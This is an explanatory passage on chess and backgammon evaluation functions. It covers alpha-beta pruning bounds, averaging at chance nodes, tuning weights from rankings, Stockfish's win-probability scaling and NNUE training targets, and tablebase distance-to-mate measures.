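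*b*<sup>⌈*n*/2⌉</sup> + *b*<sup>⌊*n*/2⌋</sup> − 1

leaves, where the brackets mean rounding *n*/2 up and down. The Chessprogramming wiki credits this result to Michael Levin in 1961. With 30 moves per position and six plies, the full tree has 729 million leaves and the best case has 53,999. This is about twice the square root of the full number. A program with perfect ordering could therefore search about twice as deep in the same time.

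To order moves perfectly, a program would have to know the best move in every position, and then it would not need to search. Programs guess the order instead. The course handout *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* recommends sorting the moves by the scores of the positions they lead to, and describes the best case as reasonably close to what usually happens. Abramson puts the average gain in depth at only 25 per cent. The difference probably comes from move ordering, since theoretical averages usually assume a random order.

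### When the program has to average

Suppose a player chooses between option L, which leads to a score of 1 or 9, and option R, which leads to 4 or 5. In one version of the game a fair coin picks the score, and in the other an opponent does. The player could use the scores as they are or take their square roots, which is a strictly increasing change for positive numbers.

| | Option L | Option R | Better option |
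|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 or 9 | 4 or 5 | |
| Coin decides: mean score | 5 | 4.5 | L |
| Opponent decides: lowest score | 1 | 4 | R |
| Square roots of the scores | 1 or 3 | 2 or 2.24 | |
| Coin decides: mean square root | 2 | 2.12 | R |
| Opponent decides: lowest square root | 1 | 2 | R |

Against the opponent, R is better on both the original scale and the square-root scale. With the coin, L is better on the original scale, because it gains 4 points over R if the coin lands well (9 instead of 5) and loses only 3 if it lands badly (1 instead of 4). After the player takes square roots, the gain is about 0.76 and the loss is 1, so R is better. Taking square roots keeps the four scores in the same order but changes the gaps between them, and the average depends on those gaps.

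Changing the scale is still harmless if *g*(*x*) = *ax* + *b* with *a* greater than 0, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The mean of the new scores is then *a* times the old mean plus *b*, so the options stay in the same order. Any other strictly increasing *g* changes the player's preferences in at least one choice, because there are two scores *x* and *y* for which the value of *g* at their midpoint differs from the average of *g*(*x*) and *g*(*y*). A player offered either the midpoint score for certain or a fair coin toss between *x* and *y* would be indifferent on the old scale, but not on the new one.

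Backgammon programs face this problem because the players roll dice before each move. A program that looks beyond the present roll has to add chance nodes to its tree, which are points where the dice decide what happens next. The lecture slides in UMass' *Adversarial Search Continued* (2011) set out the usual method, called expectiminimax. The program handles both players' moves as minimax search does, and at a chance node it calculates

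*V*(*P*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> *p<sub>s</sub>* *V*(*P<sub>s</sub>*),

where *p<sub>s</sub>* is the probability of roll *s* and *P<sub>s</sub>* is the position with that roll to play. An evaluation function that orders all positions correctly can still lead this program to a bad move, if it spaces them wrongly. Order is enough only for a program that knows its roll, considers each legal way to play it, and picks the position with the highest score without looking any further.

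Chance nodes also make pruning harder. One low score among the opponent's replies is enough to reject a move, but to reject a chance node after one low score, the program needs to know how high the remaining scores could be. Suppose a chance node has three equally likely results, no score can exceed +1, and the first two results score −0.8 and −0.6. The average can't be higher than (−0.8 − 0.6 + 1)/3, or about −0.13, so a program that already has a move worth 0 can skip the third result. Ballard (1983) extended alpha-beta search to trees with chance nodes and found that it could cut the search by more than half when the moves came in random order, and by an order of magnitude when they came in the best order. Ordinary alpha-beta search uses only the order of the scores, but this method also uses their sizes, so changing the scale can change which branches the program skips.

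Chess involves no chance, but engines that use Monte Carlo tree search still average scores. If programmers replaced every score in such an engine with its cube, the engine could choose a different move.

### Fixed margins in chess engines

Even the engines that use alpha-beta search don't rely on order alone. Gomboc and colleagues list three common techniques that depend on differences between scores:

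- With an aspiration window, the engine guesses the result, perhaps from a shallower search, and starts with alpha and beta a little below and above the guess. If the true result falls outside, the engine has to search again.
- With lazy evaluation, the engine calculates the largest parts of the score first, such as material. If the total is already too far from alpha and beta for the smaller terms to matter, it leaves them out.
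- With futility pruning, the engine skips moves near the leaves if the present score is so far below alpha that an ordinary move is unlikely to make up the difference.

A badly chosen aspiration window mostly wastes time. The other two techniques can change the move the engine plays, because a skipped position might have turned out better than the engine assumed.

Suppose an engine uses futility pruning with a margin of 1.5 pawns. If a position scores +0.4 and alpha is +2.0, the engine skips the move because 0.4 + 1.5 is only 1.9. Suppose the programmer then converts every score with *x*/(1 + |*x*|). The difference between +0.4 and +1.9 becomes about 0.37, while the difference between +5.0 and +6.5 becomes about 0.03. No single margin on the new scale is equivalent to 1.5 pawns on the old one. The engine would prune different branches and might well play different moves, even though the conversion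 preserves the order of the scores.

Gomboc and colleagues think that scores in pawns are ordinal, and they ask why subtracting them still works in engines. One of their answers is that programmers choose the margins by trial and error, which already adjusts them somewhat to the scale. Another is that between −2 and +2 pawns, where most of the important decisions fall, equal differences in score may stand for nearly equal differences in the chance of success. They don't test this suggestion. The first seems safer, but it means that a margin tuned for one evaluation function may be wrong for its replacement.

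### Learning from rankings

If a search needs only the order of positions, a programmer can try to learn just the order. Good proposed this in his 1968 paper. A chess master would rank fifty positions from best to worst, and the programmer would adjust the evaluation function until its ranking was close to the master's. Ranking fifty positions puts 1,225 pairs in order, so the master would provide a good deal of information without scoring any of them.

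Most early work used experts' moves instead. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1967 counted how often each feature of a position favoured some other move over the one the expert had played. This is also a kind of ranking, but the expert identifies only the best move. Gomboc and colleagues describe two cautionary results from later chess research. Tony Marsland got good results by tuning a program to place the recommended move near the top of its list, but did worse when he tried to force it to the very top. The team behind Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, fitted their program to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games and found that agreeing with grandmasters more often was "not really the same thing" as playing better.

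Tesauro first trained a neural network to score backgammon moves, using scores from experts. He came to think that this was the wrong thing to ask of experts, because they rarely think in absolute scores and would take far too long to score every legal move, including the obviously bad ones. It is much easier to record the move an expert plays and the alternatives. So in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, he trained a new network on pairs of positions to output 1 if the first was better and 0 if the second was.

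A network that only compares positions might rank *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*. It might also choose a different position when the same two are entered in the opposite order. Tesauro prevented both problems by building the network from two identical halves. Each half takes one position and reduces it to a single number, and the output depends on the difference between the two numbers. Swapping the positions reverses the output, so the choice stays the same, and the rankings can't form a cycle because they follow the order of the numbers. Each half is therefore an evaluation function, although Tesauro had set out to avoid scores.

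The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. He trained separate networks for five types of position and tested each on 200 held-out positions. In the largest and most difficult category, the new network chose his preferred move 65 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the old one, and used about 300 weights instead of 8,000. The new networks did about six percentage points better than the old ones in two other categories and about the same in the remaining two.

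The new networks won 64 per cent of complete games against Gammontool, a commercial program, compared with 59 per cent for the old networks. Against Tesauro, the share of wins rose from about 35 to 42 per cent, but the old networks had played him only 100 times, so that difference could easily be chance. The old and new networks also differed in size and in how they represented the board, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from learning by comparison.

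Gomboc and colleagues report that Tesauro later used the method to show that the 1996 version of Deep Blue gave too little weight to king safety, and that the team raised those weights before the 1997 match with Kasparov. But Hoki and Kaneko (2014) note that the developers created or tuned most of Deep Blue's features and weights by hand.

### Tuning by rank correlation

Gomboc and colleagues did something close to what Good proposed, on a much larger scale. They took 649,698 positions from *Chess Informant*, a series of books in which strong players annotate important games. The annotators use seven symbols, ranging from a decisive advantage for Black, through equality, to a decisive advantage for White. These symbols rank positions but don't measure how much better one is than another.

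To compare a program's scores with the annotators' symbols, they used a statistic called Kendall's tau. It counts the pairs of positions that both put in the same order (*S*<sup>+</sup>) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*S*<sup>−</sup>), and divides the difference by the number of all pairs, *n*:

*τ* = (*S*<sup>+</sup> − *S*<sup>−</sup>)/*n*.

Suppose an annotator ranks four positions from worst to best and a program scores them, in that order, −0.2, +0.5, +0.3 and +2.0. The program orders one of the six pairs wrongly, so Kendall's *τ* is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Changing the last score to +9.0 would not change *τ*, because the order of the scores would stay the same.

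They first checked whether *τ* had anything to do with good play. Programs generally play better when they search deeper, so a useful measure should rise with depth. For Crafty, a strong chess engine by Robert Hyatt, *τ* rose at every step, from 0.21 at one ply to 0.64 at ten. Leaving out ties, Crafty agreed with the annotators on about 63 per cent of the pairs at one ply and 88 per cent at ten. (About a sixth of all pairs were ties, mostly because there are only seven symbols, so *τ* could not have risen much above 0.83.)

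They then set eleven of Crafty's weights to 50, which made a knight or a bishop worth half a pawn, and tried to recover the weights from the rankings. A program repeatedly nudged each weight up and down to find changes that increased *τ*. Before tuning, the altered version scored 2.4 per cent in 400 games against the original. After 300 rounds of tuning it scored 51 per cent, and the knight and the bishop were each worth nearly three pawns. In later rounds the score varied between about 45 and 50 per cent.

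So the order of the positions was enough to recover at least these eleven of the weights that Hyatt had tuned by hand over years. The tuning program also found how many pawns a knight is worth, though no annotator had supplied that number. It could infer the number from rankings because some positions have an extra knight on one side and extra pawns on the other.

The method went wrong when they started from Crafty's normal weights. The weight for king safety rose to almost four times its usual value, and after 125 rounds the program scored only 34 per cent in a 60-game match. They attributed this to the sample, which had about four times as many positions where White had a decisive advantage as positions where Black had a slight one. Since every pair counted equally, the program could increase *τ* by getting the common types right even if it got the rare ones wrong. When they used equal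 numbers of each type, the problem went away, but the tuned program was still no stronger than the original. These matches were too short to detect small changes, though. Before any tuning, Crafty had scored 53 per cent against an identical copy of itself.

Tuning Crafty on the annotators' judgements began to remove its penalty for blocked pawns, since a blocked position is not bad in itself. Hyatt had added the penalty because Crafty often played against people, who handle such positions better than programs do. The disagreement raised the question of whose ranking a program should learn. Both rankings can be reasonable, because the annotators were judging the position and Hyatt was also considering who would have to play it.

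### How much worse is the second-best move?

Suppose an engine scores the three legal moves in one position at +0.5, +0.4 and −3.0, and those in another at +0.5, −2.9 and −3.0. Some strictly increasing function turns the first set of scores into the second, so the two sets are equivalent on an ordinal scale. But a player would see a large difference, because choosing the second-best move hardly matters in the first position, while only one move is any good in the second. An engine that has found that move may play it at once to save time for later. That decision depends on the size of the gap between the best and second-best scores.

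The doubling cube in backgammon raises a similar problem. A player may offer to double the stake, and the opponent must either accept or give up the game at the present stake. Let the stake be one point and *p* the opponent's chance of winning. If there are no further doubles and no wins that count extra, accepting is worth 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 points on average, and refusing is worth −1, so the opponent should accept if *p* is more than 25 per cent. Even a perfect ranking of positions doesn't show which ones are above that threshold.

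Tesauro hoped that the scores inside his comparison network would eventually help a program use the doubling cube. But he had trained the network only to predict which of two positions an expert would prefer, so no particular score corresponded to, say, a 25 per cent chance of winning. His later program, TD-Gammon, learned from the results of games it played against itself. According to UMass, it received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing otherwise, so its scores were estimates of the chance of winning.

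## How scores are converted into chances of winning

TD-Gammon learned its scores from the results of games, so they were already chances of winning. A score in pawns has to be converted, and one of the simplest methods comes from Good's 1968 paper. Good assumed that each advantage adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds of winning. The odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning, so a player with a 75 per cent chance has odds of 3 to 1. Adding a fixed amount to the logarithm multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which Good estimated at about five for an extra pawn.

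Leaving draws aside, a player who is a pawn ahead in an otherwise even position then has odds of 5 to 1, which is a chance of 83 per cent. Two extra pawns make the odds 25 to 1 (96 per cent) and three make them 125 to 1 (99 per cent). If *s* is the score in pawns and *p* the chance of winning,

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *s* ln 5, or *p* = 1/(1 + 5<sup>−*s*</sup>).

This is a logistic curve, steepest at *s* = 0 and flattening towards 0 and 1 at the ends, so no score can be worth more than a guaranteed win. It also gives a meaning to Shannon's method of adding up separate advantages, because each advantage multiplies the odds of winning by its own factor.

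Sune Fischer and Pradu Kannan fitted such a curve to 405,460 computer games in 2007, according to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Pawn Advantage, Win Percentage, and Elo*. They considered only material, in positions reached after five plies without a capture. Their curve is *p* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*s*/4</sup>), so an extra pawn multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8, and a player who is one pawn ahead has a 64 per cent chance. This is much less than Good's 83 per cent, but the two figures probably measure different things. Good's factor is for an extra pawn with everything else equal, while in real games a player who is a pawn behind often has something in return, such as an attack.

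### What a score should predict

A curve fitted to results depends on who played the games. In *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, Abramson (1987) looked for a way to define what an evaluation function should estimate that would work for any game and any players. He pointed out that programs for solving sliding-tile puzzles already had such a definition. Their evaluation functions estimate the number of moves in the shortest solution, so the more accurate of two functions is better. Nobody had defined what an evaluation function for a two-player game should estimate. Abramson proposed the average result of the game if both sides choose all their remaining moves at random.

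One of his illustrations is a version of Nim with a single pile of five stones. The players take turns removing one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the values for the player to move are as follows.

| Stones left | True value | Average under random play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | +1 | +1/3 |
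| 5 | −1 | −1/9 |

With one stone left, the player has to take it and loses. With two left, taking one wins and taking both loses, so the average is 0. Each of the other rows is calculated in the same way from the rows above it. A player who always leaves the number of stones with the lowest average for the opponent finds the winning move whenever there is one. With five stones, every move loses against perfect play, but leaving two or three stones gives a random opponent a lower average than leaving four.

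The obvious objection, as Abramson knew, is that real players don't move at random. In the earlier chess position with Black's knight on b4, White has 20 legal moves, one of which is checkmate. A random player would choose it 5 per cent of the time, while any competent player would see it at once.

Abramson relied mainly on experiments. He first used small variants of tic-tac-toe and Othello, where a computer can work out every correct move, and checked how often the exact average result of random play led to a correct move. Full-sized Othello is too large for exact calculation, so he estimated the average from a sample of random games. He then played a program using this estimate against one using an evaluation function designed by experts, with neither looking ahead. He reports that the random-play scores led to good moves in the small games and that the program using them performed well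 against the experts' function in full-sized Othello.

Sampling was far too slow for practical use. Estimating a chance near one half from a hundred random games gives a standard error of five percentage points, so distinguishing two moves that differ by one point takes many thousands of games. Abramson therefore used regression to find weights for visible features that reproduced the sampled averages, first in Othello and then in chess. He found that the resulting functions still played well against related ones. The match in full-sized Othello involved no search, so it does not show how well random-play averages would work as leaf scores in a deep search.

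Jens Christensen and Richard Korf, who was Abramson's thesis adviser, had proposed a different requirement in *A Unified Theory of Heuristic Evaluation Functions and Its Application to Learning* (1986). The score should predict the result of the game and stay constant as long as both sides play their best moves. Only the true value meets both conditions exactly, because a score that equals the result at the end and never changes under best play must equal that result at every earlier position too. The random-play average in Nim fails the second condition, since a player with four stones left has an average of +1/3, which rises to +1 after the best move.

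A program can still learn from the requirement that a score stay the same under best play. If a position scores +0.5 and a search finds that best play leads to a position that scores +2.0, at least one of the scores is wrong, and the program can adjust its weights to bring the two scores closer together. Christensen and Korf used their theory to learn the relative values of the chess pieces.

But a realistic chance of winning shouldn't stay constant. Suppose a position has one good move that most players miss. A player who finds it has avoided a likely mistake, so their chance of winning goes up even though the true value hasn't changed.

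### Stockfish's definition of a pawn

Stockfish's developers redefined the displayed score in 2022 because the old unit no longer worked. The engine calculates in internal units, which it used to convert for display by dividing by 208, the value of an endgame pawn in its hand-written evaluation. Its neural network had no connection to that value. *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), from Next Chess Move, a website that tests each development version of Stockfish, includes the developers' figures. In June 2020, Stockfish had an even chance of beating itself when the displayed score was +1.13. By July 2022, the score had to be +1.67.

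Since November 2022, +1.00 has meant that Stockfish has a 50 per cent chance of winning from the position when it plays against itself. Each side gets 60 seconds for the game and 0.6 seconds more for every move. The developers calculate the chance with a logistic formula,

P(win) = 1/(1 + exp((*a* − *x*)/*b*)),

where *x* is the internal score, *a* is the internal score at which the chance is 50 per cent, and *b* determines how gradually the chance rises around that point. The chance of a loss is the same formula with −*x* in place of *x*, and whatever remains is the chance of a draw. Rearranging the formula gives ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*x* − *a*)/*b*. So the log-odds are again linear in the score, as Good assumed, but even odds come at *a* instead of 0, which leaves room for draws.

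On 1 September 2026 the official development version adopted a new fit with *a* = 304 and *b* = 61 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026). At *x* = 0 the exponent is 304/61, or 4.98, and exp(4.98) is about 146, so the chance of a win is 1/147, or 0.7 per cent. The other rows of the table come from the same calculation.

| Internal score | Displayed score | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
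|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.6% | 0.7% | 50.0% |
| 152 | +0.50 | 7.6% | 92.3% | 0.1% | 53.8% |
| 304 | +1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 456 | +1.50 | 92.4% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 96.2% |
| 608 | +2.00 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

Most of the change in Stockfish's chance of winning happens between displayed scores of +0.50 and +1.50. Each additional pawn in the displayed score multiplies the odds of winning by about 146, compared with Good's figure of five, but this unit no longer represents the value of an actual pawn.

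To fit the curve, the developers collect games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. A program counts how often each combination of result, move number, material and score occurs. For example, one entry in Stockfish's instructions counts 668,132 positions from drawn games, on the first move, with all the pieces on the board and a score of 35 centipawns. The September 2026 fit used about 109 million positions from 2 million games. The games began from openings that favour one side, so only half of the positions came from drawn games, even though the model gives a 98.6 per cent chance of a draw at a score of 0.00.

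The values 304 and 61 apply only at the model's reference point, a material total of 58. The total counts both sides' pieces at their traditional values, so it is 78 at the start of a game and 58 after an exchange of queens and a pair of pawns. At other totals, *a* and *b* are slightly different. The published coefficients give an internal score of 304 a 57 per cent chance of winning with all the pieces on the board, but only 37 per cent when the total has fallen to 20.

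The developers repeat the fit periodically because new networks change the internal scale. Kominek's *New Stockfish 15,1 evaluations* (2023) lists 394 internal units per displayed pawn in February 2023. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024) gives 345 after a refit, and its *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) gives 385 after another. When the figure dropped to 304 in September 2026, positions that the engine had shown as about +0.78 became +1.00.

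Kominek's table also gives a 100 per cent chance of winning at +2.50. Another forum member, Uri Blass, asked how many games had reached that score and whether Stockfish had won all of them or, say, 9,997 out of 10,000. Kominek didn't have the counts. The figure is rounded, because the formula never quite reaches 100 per cent. The formula also gives a chance of winning for every score, even if few games reached it.

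### Different chances for different players

The free chess site Lichess applies a different curve to Stockfish's scores. If *c* is the score in centipawns, the formula that Lichess publishes simplifies to

Win% = 100/(1 + exp(−0.00368208*c*)).

Lichess based its curve for converting engine scores on games between players rated 2300 on the site. The result is better read as an expected score than as the chance of winning, which is what Lichess calls it, because the curve gives 50 per cent at 0.00, where many games end in draws. At +1.00 it gives 59 per cent, compared with 75 per cent when Stockfish plays itself.

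The blogger jk_182 suspected that this curve was too flat for grandmasters, and fitted another in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*. The data came from about 4,500 recent classical games, narrowed to those in which one player was rated over 2500 and the opponent was within 50 points. The new constant is 0.007545 instead of 0.00368208, which makes the curve about twice as steep.

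| Displayed score | Lichess players | Grandmasters | Stockfish against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.50 | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 75% |
| +3.00 | 75% | 91% | 100% |

At +3.00 the stronger players score more, because they are less likely to throw away a winning position. At +0.50 the grandmasters have a higher expected score than Stockfish, because the engine can nearly always hold a position that is half a pawn worse, while a grandmaster's opponent sometimes makes a mistake. The figure of 91 per cent is probably too high, since jk_182 found that the logistic curve overestimates results from about +3 upwards. A curve based on the arctangent fitted better in that range, though it was slightly too low.

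More than one of these curves can be right, because the chance of winning from the same position also depends on the mistakes the players will make later. According to Stockfish's FAQ, draws are less common in very fast games, and a player with a negative score may well win against a weak opponent. Anyone giving an expected score therefore needs to state the group of players and the time limit.

The conversion formula also needs a stated unit for the score. Stockfish scored a position it had a 50 per cent chance of winning at +1.67 in July 2022 and at +1.00 from that November. A website that applied the present Lichess formula throughout would have given such a position an expected score of 65 per cent before the change and 59 per cent after it, even though people were playing no better or worse.

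Lichess uses the conversion to grade moves, because a three-pawn drop in score can matter a great deal or very little. On its curve, a drop from 0.00 to −3.00 lowers a player's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, while a drop from +9.00 to +6.00 lowers it by about 6. A second formula converts these losses into accuracies of 31 and 75 per cent.

Lichess adds that no move can increase a player's winning chances from an engine's standpoint, since a good move only confirms that the position was already good. This is Christensen and Korf's second condition, and it suits a grading scheme in which the best move should not lower the player's winning chances. It fits less well with a curve based on people's results, because a person who finds a difficult move improves on the chances of a typical player in the same position.

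### What a neural network learns to predict

The curves so far convert scores that already exist. Programmers also use such curves to produce the scores, because training a neural network requires a target for each position. The first official network learned from scores that Stockfish had given to millions of positions after a search of moderate depth, according to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*. The training program can combine search scores like these with the results of games:

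target = *w* × (expected score from the search) + (1 − *w*) × (result of the game).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the developers choose *w*, a number between 0 and 1. To get the expected score, the program puts the search score through two logistic curves, one for the chance of a win and one for the chance of a loss, and combines the two chances. The curves have the same form as those in the display model but their own constants. Programmers call S-shaped functions like these sigmoids.

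Suppose a search score converts to 0.75, the game ended in a draw, and *w* is 0.8. The target is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. If the network's own score for the position converts to 0.60, the error is 0.10, and the training program adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it.

The game result and the search score both have faults. A game's result is a fact, but a blunder thirty moves later can change it from 1 to 0, however good the position was. A search score is steadier, but it contains the errors of the evaluation function that the search used. With *w* = 1, the network learns only to predict what a search would find. One contributor to *Choice of loss function to train a neural network evaluation* (2023) understood, secondhand, that Stockfish was using that setting at the time. Even with this setting, the network may learn from results indirectly if the program that scored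 the positions had learned from them.

The sigmoid gives errors in close positions more weight during training. If the program compared scores in pawns, mistaking +9 for +12 would count as much as mistaking 0 for +3, but after conversion the first error is nearly zero.

Programmers disagree about how heavily to penalise the errors that remain. In the forum thread *TL;DR*, Matthijs Tijink (2026) asked why most chess programmers square the error instead of using cross-entropy, which statisticians often prefer for probabilities. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If a player fails to win, the penalty is 4.6 for a forecast of a 99 per cent chance of winning and 9.2 for a forecast of 99.99 per cent. With squared error, the two penalties are nearly the same.

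Morgan Redding replied that the extra penalty makes no sense in chess, because going from 99.99 to 99 per cent loses about as many points, on average, as going from 50.99 to 50 per cent. This is an argument from utility, since it weights errors in proportion to the loss for a player who wants points. Redding noted that it doesn't explain why squaring the error works better than using its plain size.

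The few tests in the thread mostly favour squared error. Cosmo Bobak trained a network with cross-entropy and found it about 6 Elo points weaker over 9,362 games, with a margin of error of about 4. Tijink's test was too short to show a difference. Jonathan Rosenthal had found that mixing the two methods worked better than either alone in his engine, Winter. Tomasz Sobczyk, who described the choice as "whatever works in practice", wrote that Stockfish had started with cross-entropy, moved to squared error, and now raises the error to the power 2.5 with some further corrections.

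A target of 0.75 also doesn't specify the chance of a draw. Chris Bao observed in the same thread that, between engines, it almost always means equal chances of a win and a draw. It could also mean a 75 per cent chance of a win and a 25 per cent chance of a loss. A network trained on expected scores alone has the same target for both positions, although a cautious player, such as the one who valued a draw at 0.7, should prefer the first.

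### Changing the display or changing the move

According to the developers' note, the September 2026 refit "only affects the displayed" values. Stockfish chooses its move using internal scores and converts the final score afterwards, so the refit could not change which move it plays. Lichess's curve cannot change the move either, because Lichess applies it to scores that Stockfish has already calculated.

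Fitting the evaluation function itself to game results, by contrast, can change how the program ranks positions, and therefore which moves it plays. A code example in *How do NNUEs self train?* shows the usual method, which is to convert each position's score with a sigmoid, compare it with the result of the game, and adjust the weights to minimize the average squared error. If this raises the value of a knight from 3 pawns to 3.3, a program that was indifferent between a knight and three pawns will now keep the knight.

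Even Stockfish's display formula could change which move the engine chooses if the engine applied it at the leaves of the search, because the conversion depends on material as well as on the score. Suppose one leaf has an internal score of 304 with 20 points of material left, and another has 290 with 58 points left. The formula gives the first a 37 per cent chance of a win and the second 44 per cent. Stockfish ranks the first leaf higher because its score is higher, but an engine that compared the chances of winning would choose the second.

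## Why perfect win, draw and loss values are not enough

A program that knew whether every position was a win, a draw or a loss could still fail to win a won game. Shannon's ideal function, which assigns only these three values, identifies the moves that keep a win, but in some positions nearly every move does. The values then give the program no basis for choosing moves that lead to checkmate over moves that postpone it.

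### Nineteen winning moves

King and rook against a lone king is one of the simplest endings to win. Suppose White has a king on b6 and a rook on h1, Black has a king on b8, and it is White's turn. White has 19 legal moves, 14 with the rook and five with the king. None of them allows Black to capture the rook or leaves Black in stalemate (a draw in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check). So all 19 keep the win, and one of them, rook to h8, is checkmate.

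A program that has perfect values and looks one ply ahead scores all 19 moves at +1. If it chooses among them at random, it has about a 5 per cent chance of giving checkmate. If it always takes the first of the equal moves on its list, it may never give checkmate. It might move the rook to g1 and then, after the black king goes to c8, move the rook back to h1. If the black king then returns to b8, the position repeats, and Black can claim a draw when it occurs for the third time. A program that varied its moves could avoid the repetition but still fail to give checkmate before the fifty-move rule made the game a draw.

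No single move in this sequence throws away the win. At every move the program relies on playing correctly later, without ever doing it.

The problem disappears if the true value accounts for the moves already played. Suppose White has made 40 moves since the last capture or pawn move. White has ten left, so any position in which mate takes more than ten moves is a draw. Since the game can't go on forever, a program that always chooses a move that keeps this value at "won" must eventually win, though it might waste dozens of moves first. But tablebases usually store one entry for each arrangement of the pieces, regardless of the moves that led to it.

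### Distance to mate and distance to the next capture

Many tablebases therefore store a distance as well as a result. The most natural one is the distance to mate, the number of plies until checkmate if the winner plays the fastest win and the loser holds out as long as possible. Let *d* be this distance. It is 0 at checkmate, and the program that builds the table works backwards with two rules:

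- If the winning side is to move, *d* is 1 plus the smallest distance among the positions that follow.
- If the losing side is to move, *d* is 1 plus the largest distance among the positions that follow.

If White always moves to the position with the smallest distance, *d* falls by 1 with each White move and by at least 1 with each Black reply. It can't fall below 0, so White must eventually give checkmate.

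The Syzygy tablebases use a second measure, the distance to the next capture or pawn move. It takes account of the fifty-move rule, under which even the fastest mate can come too late. A program that minimises this distance avoids such draws where possible, but it may push a pawn at once instead of giving checkmate in three moves. It still makes progress, because a game can contain at most 30 captures and 96 pawn moves.

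Engines use a similar idea when their own search finds a forced mate. They score the mate as *M* − *n*, where *M* is larger than any ordinary score and *n* is the number of plies from the current position to the mate. With *M* = 10,000, three of White's rook moves in the example compare as follows.

| White's move | True value | White moves needed for mate | Mate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to h8 | +1 | 1 | 9,999 |
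| Rook to c1 | +1 | 2 | 9,997 |
| Rook to g1 | +1 | 3 | 9,995 |

Forced mates of different lengths are all wins, and the tournament result would be the same. But an engine that scored every forced mate at 10,000 could find a mate in three, play a move that still left it with a mate in three, and repeat this indefinitely.

Researchers who test engines against tablebases often count a move as a mistake only if it changes the result. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero this way and found that a strong network, even without search, made no mistakes in 24,692 positions with king and rook against king. By that measure, the program that moves its rook back and forth between h1 and g1 makes no mistakes either. Haque and colleagues left open how often an engine that keeps the win but lengthens the path to mate would run into the fifty-move rule.

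### Beal's three numbers

Once a program can look up some positions in a tablebase, its search has to combine exact values with estimates. Don Beal, a computer scientist at the University of London, pointed out in *The Nature of Minimax Search* (1999) that a program that treats both kinds of value alike can't tell whether the result at the root is certain. Engines usually search to one ply, then two, then three, so they waste time searching deeper if they don't notice that the answer is already exact.

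A program that marks each value only as exact or estimated can fail to recognize a certain result. Suppose Black has two moves. After the first, White can choose between a known draw and a known loss, so the position is a draw. After the second, White can choose between a known draw and a move that the program estimates at 0. The program would mark the second position and the root as estimated. But the root is certainly a draw, because Black can get a draw with the first move, and the second gives White at least a draw.

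Beal's solution, which he called nested minimax, passes three numbers up the tree: the usual score, a lower bound on the true value and an upper bound. At White's positions the program takes the largest of each, and at Black's the smallest. In the example, White's lower and upper bounds are both 0 if Black plays the first move, and 0 and +1 if Black plays the second. The smaller lower bound and the smaller upper bound are both 0, so the true value at the root must be 0, whatever the estimate was.

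This solves a different problem from the one in the rook ending, where all three numbers are +1 after each of White's 19 moves, so the program can use them to stop searching but not to choose a move. Beal left distances out of his examples and noted that including them would not affect the argument.

### When deeper search should change the score

Engines had trouble with the rook ending in practice too. In *Detecting Fortresses in Chess*, Guid and Bratko (2012) tested Rybka 2.1c, a version of the highest-rated program of 2006, without tablebases. At search depths of four plies or more, it gave every won position in this ending the same score, 4.92, unless its search reached checkmate.

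Rybka played 100 games from positions in which the fastest mate took 16 moves, against a tablebase playing Black's best defence. Searching ten plies, it failed to win 19 of the games and took 32 moves on average to win the rest. A ten-ply search can find a mate in five, so Rybka had to get within five moves of mate without any guidance from its scores. It sometimes failed to win even at 12 plies, although it implemented the fifty-move rule.

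At two plies, where the scores still varied, Rybka won every game, and its scores rose on average as the games went on. Those games began from random positions, many of which were probably easier, so the comparison is not quite fair. Still, it is hard to explain why a stronger search would fail at all unless the constant score caused the failure. Later versions of Rybka did not have the problem.

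Guid and Bratko concluded that an evaluation function must show the direction towards a win as well as recognise that a position is won. This conflicts with Christensen and Korf's requirement that a score stay constant under best play. Rybka's score in the rook ending met that requirement until the search found mate, but it was useless as a guide because it stayed constant.

If scores reflect progress, they should also rise with search depth in won positions, because a deeper search looks at positions nearer the end of the game. In *Influence of Search Depth on Position Evaluation* (2017), Guid and Bratko used Stockfish 8 on a large set of positions from real games and found that deeper searches tended to raise scores in won positions and lower them in lost ones. Guid had already concluded in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving* (2010) that deeper searches move a score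 towards the value at the end of the game, rather than towards some ideal value for the position, such as +2.3.

A score of +2.3 from a 20-ply search does not necessarily indicate a better move than +2.1 from a 10-ply search, because part of the difference may come from the extra depth. This matters because engines search some moves more deeply than others.

Guid and Bratko also used the pattern to look for fortresses, positions in which one side has much more material but can't break through. In one such position, with a queen against a bishop, Rybka's score stayed between −6.80 and −6.74 at every depth from 2 to 20 plies, although the true value was a draw. In twelve fortresses from an endgame manual, the scores of Rybka and another program, Houdini, barely changed beyond a certain depth.

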